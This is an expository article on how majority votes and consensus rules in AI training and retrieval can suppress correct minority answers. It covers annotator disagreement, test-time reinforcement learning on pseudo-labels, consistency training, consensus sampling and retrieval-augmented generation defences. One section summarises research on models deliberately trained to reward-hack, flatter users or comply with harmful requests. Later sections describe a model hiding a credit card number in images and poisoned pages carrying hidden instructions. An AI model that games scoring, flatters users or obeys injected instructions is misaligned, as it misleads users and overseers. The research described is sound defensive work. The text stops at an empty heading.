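Suppose five annotators judge the remark "You're so articulate for someone from there". Two belong to the group it targets and find it insulting, while the other three see a compliment. The majority label is "not insulting", and a model trained on that label learns to treat the remark as if all five had agreed.

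A **soft label** records the share of votes instead, which here is 40% for "insulting". If the model gives that answer a probability of q, the usual training penalty is

−0.4 · ln q − 0.6 · ln(1 − q).

This is smallest when q is 0.4, so the model learns that people disagree about the remark and by how much.

A soft label still depends on whom the developer recruits. Suppose the targeted group makes up 10% of all annotators, and everyone votes as in the example. If the developer picks five annotators at random for each remark, the average soft label will be 10%. A majority vote would label such remarks insulting less than 1% of the time. Recruiting more annotators at random would make the soft label more precise, but it would still be about 10%.

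A soft label also leaves out who cast which vote. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept this information by training one model with a separate output for each annotator. For the remark above, such a model would try to predict each annotator's vote, two for "insulting" and three against. On seven yes-or-no tasks, their model predicted the majority's answer at least as well as a model trained only on majority labels, and its predictions better indicated where annotators would disagree.

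**Jury learning**, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets a developer decide whose votes count by specifying the make-up of a jury. A model then predicts how annotators with those characteristics would vote. If everyone votes as in the example, a 12-member jury with eight members from the targeted group would find the remark insulting by eight votes to four, while a jury with only two would find it not insulting by ten to two.

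Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, and the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's make-up affects the results, but not that the new classifications were better. Developers using this method must state openly whose views should decide, whereas under a majority vote that depends on who happened to be recruited.

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition for researchers, tested the two main alternatives to majority labels on four datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. In one part, systems predicted the distribution of votes, and in the other, they predicted individual annotators' answers. The two are worth testing separately because a system can correctly predict that 40% of people will object to a remark without being able to predict which people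 will.

### What happens when training keeps the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

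People disagreed on 85% of the answers, where disagreement meant any difference on a five-point scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The team then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on these ratings, handling disagreement in several ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's ratings. Some of this gain may have come from the amount of data, because each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one. Another language model judged the toxicity, and its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. The result is still good evidence that keeping disagreement need not make a model less safe.

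People sorted into demographic groups still disagree with others in their group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group and found values from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed no better than chance about which texts stereotyped speakers of their dialect. This fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's point that belonging to a group does not guarantee a particular standpoint. A developer who replaces the overall majority with a majority within each group will therefore outvote the people who disagree with most of their own group.

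### Telling careless labels from real disagreement

Some minority labels are mistakes, and a majority vote is an easy way to remove them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had more than one label for 67,625 lines of web text, and the labels differed on 2,137 of these. The team read the disputed lines and found that many were English phrases common on websites. Volunteers had labelled "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili, probably because they had selected a whole page at once.

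But 1,524 of the disputed lines, or 71%, could count as real disagreement. Most of these were in Arabic. One volunteer might label a line as Egyptian Arabic and another as Modern Standard Arabic. Both labels could be defensible because the varieties blend into one another. A majority vote would have treated these lines like the mistakes. The team instead removed the obvious errors and kept one copy of a line for each label it could not rule out.

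Reading every disputed item is practical for 2,000 lines but not for millions. A developer can also check which items an annotator disagrees with the others on. Suppose an annotator differs from the majority on 40 of 100 remarks about her own group, but on only five of 100 other remarks. Carelessness would probably have produced similar rates of disagreement on both sets, so her dissent is worth reviewing. Mixing in a few questions with obvious answers, as Ali and colleagues did, helps identify people who are not paying attention.

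This comparison requires many labels from the same person. Each participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five answers, too few to show a pattern of dissent or to train a reliable model of that person's views. A developer who wants to protect outvoted annotators may therefore do better to recruit fewer people and ask each to label more items, as long as the smaller panel still includes the groups whose judgements matter.

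## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers

When no verifier can check a model's answers, a developer can sample several answers to each question and train the model on the most common one. This creates a feedback loop, because the training changes the model that generates the next set of answers.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. It works as follows:

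1. The model writes 64 answers to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and takes the most common result as the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if its result matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The model trains on 32 of the 64 answers. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.
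5. The model later returns to the question and votes again. Zuo and colleagues went through a set of 500 problems ten times, and a much smaller set of competition problems 80 times.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote among 64 answers, the correct one wins about 4% of the time and ties about 3% of the time. Training therefore nearly always rewards the wrong answer. If this lowers the correct answer's share to 35%, its chance of winning the next vote drops to about 0.5%. Taking more samples would make the wrong answer more likely to win, as it would on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong.

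The same loop helps when the correct answer starts with the 60% share. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, so it is right 52% of the time overall. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, it will be right 60% of the time, a gain of eight percentage points. But it will never correctly answer the 40 questions it used to get right 40% of the time.

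### Why average scores usually rise

The gains in practice are often much larger than eight points. Zuo and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Its score on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what it achieved when trained with the correct answers. But its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

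Wrong pseudo-labels do less damage when wrong answers are scattered, because most other wrong answers differ from the pseudo-label and correctly get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the first pseudo-labels were right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct even when every rewarded answer is wrong. Suppose 17% of a model's answers share one wrong result, 5% are correct, and the other 78% are wrong in different ways. Only the 17% earn a reward, but 78% of the rewards still count as correct because the other wrong answers earn nothing. *TRUER* reports that about 94% of the rewards in one training run were correct both early and late, but by the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

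GRPO can also amplify a weak plurality. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share f of the answers earns the reward, GRPO pushes each rewarded answer in proportion to √((1 − f)/f). An answer in a 17% plurality therefore gets 2.7 times the push of one in a 60% majority, although the plurality is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

A better explanation for the large gains is that practice on one problem helps with others. In one run, the trained model's average score ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote score. That would be impossible if training only reinforced the original majority answers, so some wrong majority answers must have become right. Training on one set of problems also improved scores on different sets. Practice on other problems can help a model with algebra, but not with isolated facts such as a village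 bakery's hours.

The gains depend heavily on the test. Zuo and colleagues raised a smaller model's score by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 points on the hardest. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained two stronger models on one collection of problems and tested them on others. The models' average scores rose only from 52.0% to 52.7% and from 29.7% to 31.4%.

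Training can also fail outright. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* ran TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and recorded the final score rather than the best score during training. Scores rose in 23 cases and fell in four. In the other three, training collapsed before it finished. In the worst of the four declines, a small model's score on multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

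### Problems that a model used to solve

Average accuracy cannot show which problems got worse, so *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through training. A problem counts as "degraded" if the model was right at least half the time early on and its accuracy later fell by more than 20 points, and as "learned" if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned.

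The results for MATH-500 differed enormously between models.

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The comparison between "degraded" and "learned" problems is lopsided because a problem that goes from 20% to 100% accuracy counts as neither, since it started above 15%. Early accuracy is also averaged over the first three checkpoints, by which time a model may already have improved. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points even though only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned, so the "learned" category must miss most of what training achieved.

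The Llama figure is harder to believe. Lin and colleagues argue that the average score hides the damage, but their breakdown by category implies that the model is right at most 44% of the time, while its reported score is 52.1%. The breakdown and the score probably measure different things. Because Llama accounts for most of the degraded problems, the pooled 21.6% is doubtful as well. The Qwen2.5 result has no such contradiction, and many more problems degraded than were learned there too.

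Lin and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no answer key. Their **flip rate** is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It is high while the samples are split among several answers and falls once one answer dominates. With Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the rate collapsed. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it won almost none. Lin and colleagues call the short period in which the correct answer can still win the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window".

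A falling flip rate shows that the model has settled on an answer to a problem, but not which answer. A developer could use the flip rate to choose problems for a human to check early, while the correct answer still appears among the samples.

These studies used small models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion parameters and at most 32 billion, and tested them mainly on mathematics. Lin and colleagues found the most damage where problems were moderately hard for the model. If problems are far too hard, the model has few correct answers to lose, and if they are easy, the majority answer is already right. Training on majority answers should therefore do less damage to much stronger models on these benchmarks, but it may still harm them on questions that they find moderately hard.

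### Repairing the vote

Researchers can't tell from votes alone which majorities are wrong, and only some of the fixes they have tried use outside evidence. The table shows how each fix could affect the correct answer with a 40% share.

| Repair | New information | Effect on the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking with tools | Results of running code | Can win if enough of its solutions pass |
| Trained checker | Other questions with known answers | Can win if the checker rejects the leading answer |
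| Abstaining when agreement is weak | None | Still loses, because 60% counts as strong agreement |
| Small rewards for minority answers | None | Loses the vote, but its share falls more slowly |
| Graph-based voting | None from outside the model | Can win if the model is more confident in it |

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes. Suppose 26 of 64 answers are correct, 38 share one wrong result, and a verified answer counts as five votes. If 13 of the correct answers and four of the wrong ones pass, the correct result wins by 78 votes to 54. For each of five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the average score was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher with this method than with plain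 voting. The method also worked on logic puzzles, but running code can't confirm a fact that somebody has to look up.

*TRUER* trains its checker on questions with known answers, concentrating on cases where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. The checker examines the most common answer first and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If neither passes, the model gets no reward for that question. Final scores were higher than with plain voting in all nine combinations of model, benchmark and checker. On the same 92,160 answers, the method cut incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365.

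Yan and colleagues' method uses no outside evidence. It gives a positive reward only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads by more than 12.5 percentage points. This excludes an answer that leads with 17% of the votes, but a wrong answer that leads by 60 to 40 still meets both conditions. The method also penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model seemed unusually uncertain while writing them, so it could penalise a correct answer on a rare topic. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the benefit came from one benchmark on which plain voting had failed. The average gain on the other four was under two points.

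To preserve correct minority answers, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any answer with at least a quarter of the votes while the flip rate is high. They also shrink the rewards on unstable problems and skip many updates on problems that were once contested but have since settled. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.3% to 45.5%. But wrong minority answers can also get the small reward, and an answer with 10% of the votes gets nothing even if it is correct.

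Guo and colleagues do almost the opposite, using a penalty to keep minority answers from becoming more likely than they were before training. This raised the average scores of their two models by 0.9 and 1.8 points. They keep the penalty mild because they concede that the minority may be right. Since protecting minority answers and penalising them can both raise the average, a higher average is not evidence that a method preserves correct minority answers.

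Graph-based voting takes into account how well the solutions that reach an answer support each other. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links solutions that reach the same result, and makes the link stronger if their reasoning is similar and the model was confident in both. Mehrish and Vascon prove that if 8 correct solutions face 24 that share a wrong result, the links among the 8 must be about 3.3 times as strong for the correct answer to win. Similar reasoning alone would rarely make them that much stronger. But given the difference in confidence they measured between correct and wrong solutions, the 8 could win even if their reasoning were no more similar than that of the 24.

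Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, this method raised scores by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. The method depends on the model being more confident when it is right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that confidence is a poor guide to correctness, and a model may confidently repeat a popular misconception.

When a question has several correct answers, training on the majority answer can suppress the others, even if a perfect checker confirms that the majority answer is correct. Asked for a prime number between 20 and 30, a model might say 23 slightly more often than 29. Rewarding the majority answer would teach it to stop saying 29. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that most existing methods still depend on how often the model gives an answer. Majority rewards would also gradually suppress a defensible minority judgement on a question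 of values.

### When consistency makes bad behaviour worse

Majority rewards are a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs when it is sampled again or when the wording or format of a question changes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods at the UK AI Security Institute. All seven share TTRL's assumption that a model's agreement with itself is a useful guide, though TTRL was not one of them.

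Africa and Mani applied the methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes the model harmful more generally.
- **Spurious correlations:** the model relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review.
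- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

Five of the methods generate new training answers. Another, activation consistency training, teaches the model to process a question the same way with and without a misleading addition.

| Behaviour | Runs in which the five methods reduced it | Average change with activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
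| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that takes the same form every time. Their sycophantic models nearly always followed one pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Similarly, wrong answers can win a vote when they agree with each other, but not when they are scattered.

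A control experiment partly supports this explanation. When the models trained on one of their own answers to each question, with no selection, reward hacking fell by about 7 points and sycophancy hardly changed. Training on a model's own output therefore accounts for much of the improvement, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from scoring, selecting or revising answers.

The sycophancy result applies mainly to models without the usual post-training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without this post-training, but it made almost no difference in the corresponding instruction-tuned models. The order of training steps may therefore matter. In a separate test, however, the score for compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

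All these results involve faults that the researchers introduced deliberately, and naturally occurring faults may behave differently. In earlier studies, activation consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions were mostly sound. Consistency training seems to reinforce whatever a model already does reliably, so a developer should test for unwanted behaviour before and after using it.

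### Training on model output for several generations

Rare answers can disappear even without a vote. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.01, a sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a new model trained only on that sample loses it. If the answer does appear, its share may rise or fall before the new model is sampled in turn. After ten generations of 100 samples each, the answer will have vanished about five times in six, while an answer that starts with a 50% share is almost certain to survive.

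Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one, and quality declined over the generations. The output lost rare events first and later bore little resemblance to the original data. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round made the decline much smaller.

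The main objection is that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to everything collected before. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew steadily with each generation when data was replaced, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-generation level when data accumulated.

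That is a strong argument against a general collapse, but a rare fact is less protected. Suppose 1% of the documents in an original collection mention the fact, and developers then add nine batches of model-written text, each as large as the original, that never mention it. The original documents remain, but the fact's share falls to 0.1%. An agreement rule would make this worse, because the models' many versions of common claims could count as confirmation while the rare fact gained no new source.

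A related worry, called "knowledge collapse", is that if many people get their information from models that give similar answers, they may encounter a narrower range of information. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright et al., 2025) compared the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, though newer models tended to produce more varied claims than older ones, and giving models documents to consult also increased variety.

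## What is lost when models or documents must agree before an answer is given

A model can learn a rare fact in training and still never state it, because the system around it may withhold any answer that other models or documents don't support. This loss is easier to undo than a loss in training, because the model still has the fact and a developer can change the rule requiring support.

### How consensus sampling works

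Consensus sampling, the method by which Kalai and colleagues favour outputs that several models could have produced, is meant for dangers that no inspection can find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. A developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
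2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have given that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are five models and the developer assumes that three are safe. The table shows what happens to an answer that some of the models give with probability 0.5 and the others never give.

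| Models that can give the answer | Average of the three lowest | Average of all five | Accepted when drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

An answer that only two models can produce never gets out, however confident those two are.

In return, the developer gets a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If the three safest models each produce something unsafe once in 100,000 answers and R is 10, the system does so at most once in 10,000, even if the other two models are malicious. The guarantee holds whichever outputs count as unsafe, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

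### What the guarantee costs

The method can also replace a rare correct answer with a common wrong one. Suppose two of the five models have learned that the village bakery closes on Tuesdays. They answer "Tuesday" with probability 0.9 and "Sunday" with probability 0.1. The other three answer "Sunday" with probability 0.99 and "Tuesday" with probability 0.01. In each round, the chance that the system outputs a given answer equals the average of the three lowest probabilities the models give it, which is 0.01 for Tuesday and about 0.40 for Sunday. With ten rounds the system almost always answers, and about 97.5% of its answers are "Sunday". A model picked at random would answer "Tuesday" 37% of the time.

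Kalai and colleagues accept that their rule can shut out a lone "genius" model, and they call this kind of loss "inherent". As a cautionary example, they cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator for cryptography. It looked like the most elegant design available when the US standards agency adopted it, but it later turned out to contain a deliberate back door.

This loss follows from the guarantee itself, which covers every set of outputs, including the set that contains only the word "Tuesday". If three of the five models never output "Tuesday", the permitted chance of outputting it is R times zero, or zero, so any method with the same guarantee would also have to block that answer. A developer can avoid the loss only by giving up part of the guarantee, for instance by exempting opening hours and other answers that could do little harm.

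The method abstains when the models' likely answers differ. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 35% for R = 10 and 4% for R = 30. But raising R from 10 to 30 also triples the permitted risk.

Overlap is highest for short, tightly specified answers such as a chemical formula. In long texts, even two honest models seldom choose the same words, and Kalai and colleagues warn that their overlap may shrink exponentially with length. They tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The system never returned one of those images, and with R = 4 it never abstained. But both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped as much as possible,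 and the test could not cover outputs that only one honest model would produce.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. It then compares each answer using the k − s models that assign it the highest probabilities (two when there are five models). In the paper's tests, this version was safer and more useful than the original.

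This fallback could let through an answer from the bakery's two informed models, but it could also let through a lie that two malicious models agree on. It also adds a term to the permitted risk: the chance of reaching the fallback multiplied by the chance that the fallback's answer is unsafe. The paper argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows, but that is true only if the models overlap enough. When they barely overlap, which is when the original method would abstain, the system uses the fallback nearly every time and the guarantee means little.

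### Answering from each page separately

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds relevant pages and the model reads them along with the question. The pages can supply facts that the model never learned. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B correctly answered 2% of questions about recent news without any pages and 61% with ten.

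But one bad page can take over the answer. When one of the ten pages contained hidden instructions to the model, accuracy fell from 61% to 1%. Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, keeps the pages apart:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, or says that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts keywords from each answer and counts in how many answers each keyword appears.
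3. The program keeps the keywords that reach a threshold. For short questions, this is a fifth of the pages that gave an answer, up to a maximum of three pages.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without seeing the pages.

With this defence, accuracy was 64% both with and without the attack. RobustRAG can also certify that an attacker who controls one page could not have made the system answer a question wrongly. A program works out every set of keywords that such an attacker could cause the system to keep, and runs the model on each set. The certificate holds if every resulting answer is correct, as was the case for 34% of the news questions. The defence made the system up to 3.65 times slower in tests with another model.

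The threshold preserves rare knowledge better than a fixed rule requiring two sources would. If one page gives the bakery's hours and nine don't mention them, only one page gives an answer, so the threshold is a fifth of a page and the single mention passes. An answer found on only one page can pass as long as no more than five pages give any answer. But an attacker's page would pass just as easily, so the correct fact isn't protected. Xiang and colleagues consider a reliable answer possible only when useful pages outnumber malicious ones.

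The loss is greater for longer answers. For short biographies, the threshold was 40% of the pages that gave an answer, capped at four, so if ten pages gave answers, a detail had to appear in four of them. Another model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Pages and method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No pages | 59.4 | 19.6 |
| Ten pages, no defence | 78.4 | 71.8 |
| Ten pages, keyword counting | 64.8 | 62.2 |
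| Ten pages, averaging word probabilities | 71.2 | 70.6 |

Keyword counting lost nearly three quarters of what the pages had added with Mistral, but less than a fifth with Llama-2, which had much less information about these people to begin with. The last row shows a gentler variant that adds up the model's next-word probabilities across pages and picks the word with the highest total. All these models are old, and the test used only 50 biographies.

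### Later defences

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that counting keywords inevitably loses information. Their method also answers from each page separately, but then uses a second model to find pairs of contradictory answers. It keeps the largest set of pages without a contradiction and gives those pages to the first model in full. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose pages rank higher in the search results. A page that adds an unusual detail without contradicting the other pages can therefore be kept.

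*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating separate answers. The method takes eight pages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and turns each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the group that lies closest to more than half of the others and passes on a weighted average of its three pages. The guarantee requires most groups to be free of bad pages, which is true with one bad page (35 of 56 groups) but not with two (20 of 56).

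PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG about 26. Across two models and three sets of questions, at most 3% of attacks succeeded against PRA-RAG, compared with 7 to 24% against RobustRAG. Under attack, RobustRAG was more accurate on all three sets with Mistral-7B, while PRA-RAG was more accurate on all three with Vicuna-7B. Even without an attack, PRA-RAG lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points with Vicuna and 1 to 6 with Mistral, compared with no defence.

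### One right page against nine copies

These defences depend on most of the pages being honest and correct. Suppose someone asks when the morning train leaves. The railway's own page lists 8:05, but nine travel sites copied last year's timetable and list 8:15.

With ten answers to count, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it comes from at least two pages. It drops the railway's "8:05" and keeps "8:15", and the model that writes the final answer isn't shown that any page disagreed. ReliabilityRAG keeps the nine copies because they agree with each other and the railway contradicts all of them. It does so even if the railway's page comes first in the search results, because it uses rank only to break ties. PRA-RAG would form 120 groups of three from the ten pages and choose one of the 84 that contain only copies.

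Grouping copied records before the vote turns the nine sites into one record, so the vote is tied at one to one. RobustRAG would then keep both times and leave the choice to the model. *ReliabilityRAG* would break the tie by search rank, so the railway would win if it ranked higher. Search rank is useful evidence here, but the method can use it only after the copies are removed.

### How models weigh pages without a rule

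A developer could instead give the model all ten pages and let it decide. Models take some account of the source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made little difference. These preferences would help the railway but hurt a little-known specialist.

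When less credible sources repeated a claim, models could come to prefer it over a claim from a more credible source. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

Paraphrases of a single web page can even persuade a model more than several different pages do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web pages on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. In one test, models read up to ten pages that all opposed their initial answer and were either different from each other or paraphrases of one page.

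| Model | Changed its answer after different pages | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With Llama, different pages were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Style may explain part of the effect, since a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred machine-written text.

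The effect weakened when the model had already seen one page on each side. Llama then gave more weight to different pages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still did the opposite. This is a practical reason to include a dissenting page among the model's sources, even one that is probably wrong. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the page supporting it came first, so Naphade suggests shuffling the pages.

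Asking a model which page decided its answer does not help much. On just 26% of questions, Llama named the page whose removal would have changed its answer most.

### Answers that hide the disagreement

A reader could still look into the matter if the answer mentioned that the pages disagree, but answers usually don't. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, inserted two contradictory statements into collections of news articles, such as two different names for a band's original singer, and asked 12 models for the name. In the shortest collections, about 1,000 words long, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. The instruction to answer "with only the full name" discouraged any mention of the conflict, but in a smaller follow-up test without that instruction, the models still missed most of the contradictions. The models used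 little or no reasoning before answering, and more reasoning might help.

Models differ widely in how likely they are to decline to choose between two claims. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was correct when neither claim had a source, Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% and OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%.

Asking models for balanced answers has little effect. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini answered 100 contentious questions from pages known to conflict. On average, 51% of the claims in its answers were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Instructions to give a balanced answer lowered this to 50%. With Qwen3-32B, the milder of two such instructions lowered the figure from 54% to 52%, and the stronger one raised it to 56%.

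### When the pages are in different languages

A page in a small language has a further disadvantage. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) gave six models English questions, each with several relevant pages and a statement supported by one of them. They translated that page and left the others in English, then had the models cite the page that supported the statement. The table shows how often four of the models cited it correctly.

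| Language of the right page | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 62.1% | 49.1% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Chinese | 59.9% | 46.3% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Bengali | 56.6% | 27.2% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 53.0% | 22.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

The content was the same in every row, apart from any translation errors. Some of the gap may arise because the statement was in English and so easier to match with an English page, though Ki and colleagues found that similarity of meaning could not fully explain it. In a separate test with one relevant and one irrelevant page, models cited the relevant page less often when only the irrelevant page was in English. The gap was usually largest when the right page was in the middle of the list.

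Much of this seems to be a preference for the language of the question. When Ki and colleagues asked in other languages, 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language did best with the right page in the question's language and the rest in English. Östling and Kurfalı asked questions in five languages and also found that many models favoured statements in the question's language. GPT-5-nano almost never chose the Russian statement unless the question was in Russian.

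Averaged over all five, models in the shortest collections favoured English over German, Turkish and Russian, but not over Chinese. In the longest collections (about 25,000 words), English had no clear advantage over German or Turkish, and models tended to favour Chinese. They disfavoured Russian at every length, although they could retrieve facts from purely Russian collections. Models from China and the West showed broadly similar patterns. Language decided the answer in fewer than 10% of cases, so it mattered much less than other features, probably including the names.

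If only Swahili pages describe a village, someone who asks about it in English is therefore less likely to see those pages cited than someone who asks in Swahili. Translating every page into the language of the question before the model reads it should narrow the gap if the translation is good, but good translation is least certain for the smallest languages.

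## How to combine value judgements that conflict

People who disagree about when a train leaves can check the railway's website, but no web page can settle whether a family should tell a frail grandmother that her grandson has been arrested. Suppose four family members want to spare her the news and two think she has a right to know. The jury theorems support the majority's answer only if one of the two answers is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be correct at all.

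### Whether a value judgement can be correct

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem applies only if what makes an answer correct does not depend on who votes, what the voters discuss beforehand or how the votes are counted.

Moral realists think there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone believes. If they are correct, the family is like a jury, and its majority view is good evidence as long as its members tend to be right and do not share a bias. These conditions are hard to check because nobody has an independent way to tell which of the family's past moral judgements were correct.

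Constructivists think people create moral facts, for example through the norms of a society. According to the encyclopedia, a jury theorem can still apply if those norms existed before the vote. If the family agreed long ago never to hide bad news from each other, four of its members can be wrong about what that agreement requires. But if the vote itself creates the standard, the winning answer is correct by definition, so the vote is not evidence of anything.

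Sceptics deny that some or all value judgements can be correct. On their view, the four-to-two split shows only how many people favour each answer.

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree, but they can often ask annotators a clearer question. Annotators asked to pick the "better" of two answers may pick the one they like, the one they think most users would like, or the one they think is right. The question "Would most users find this insulting?" has a factual answer that a survey can check, while "Is it acceptable to say this?" may not have a factual answer.

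### Fairness as a reason for majority rule

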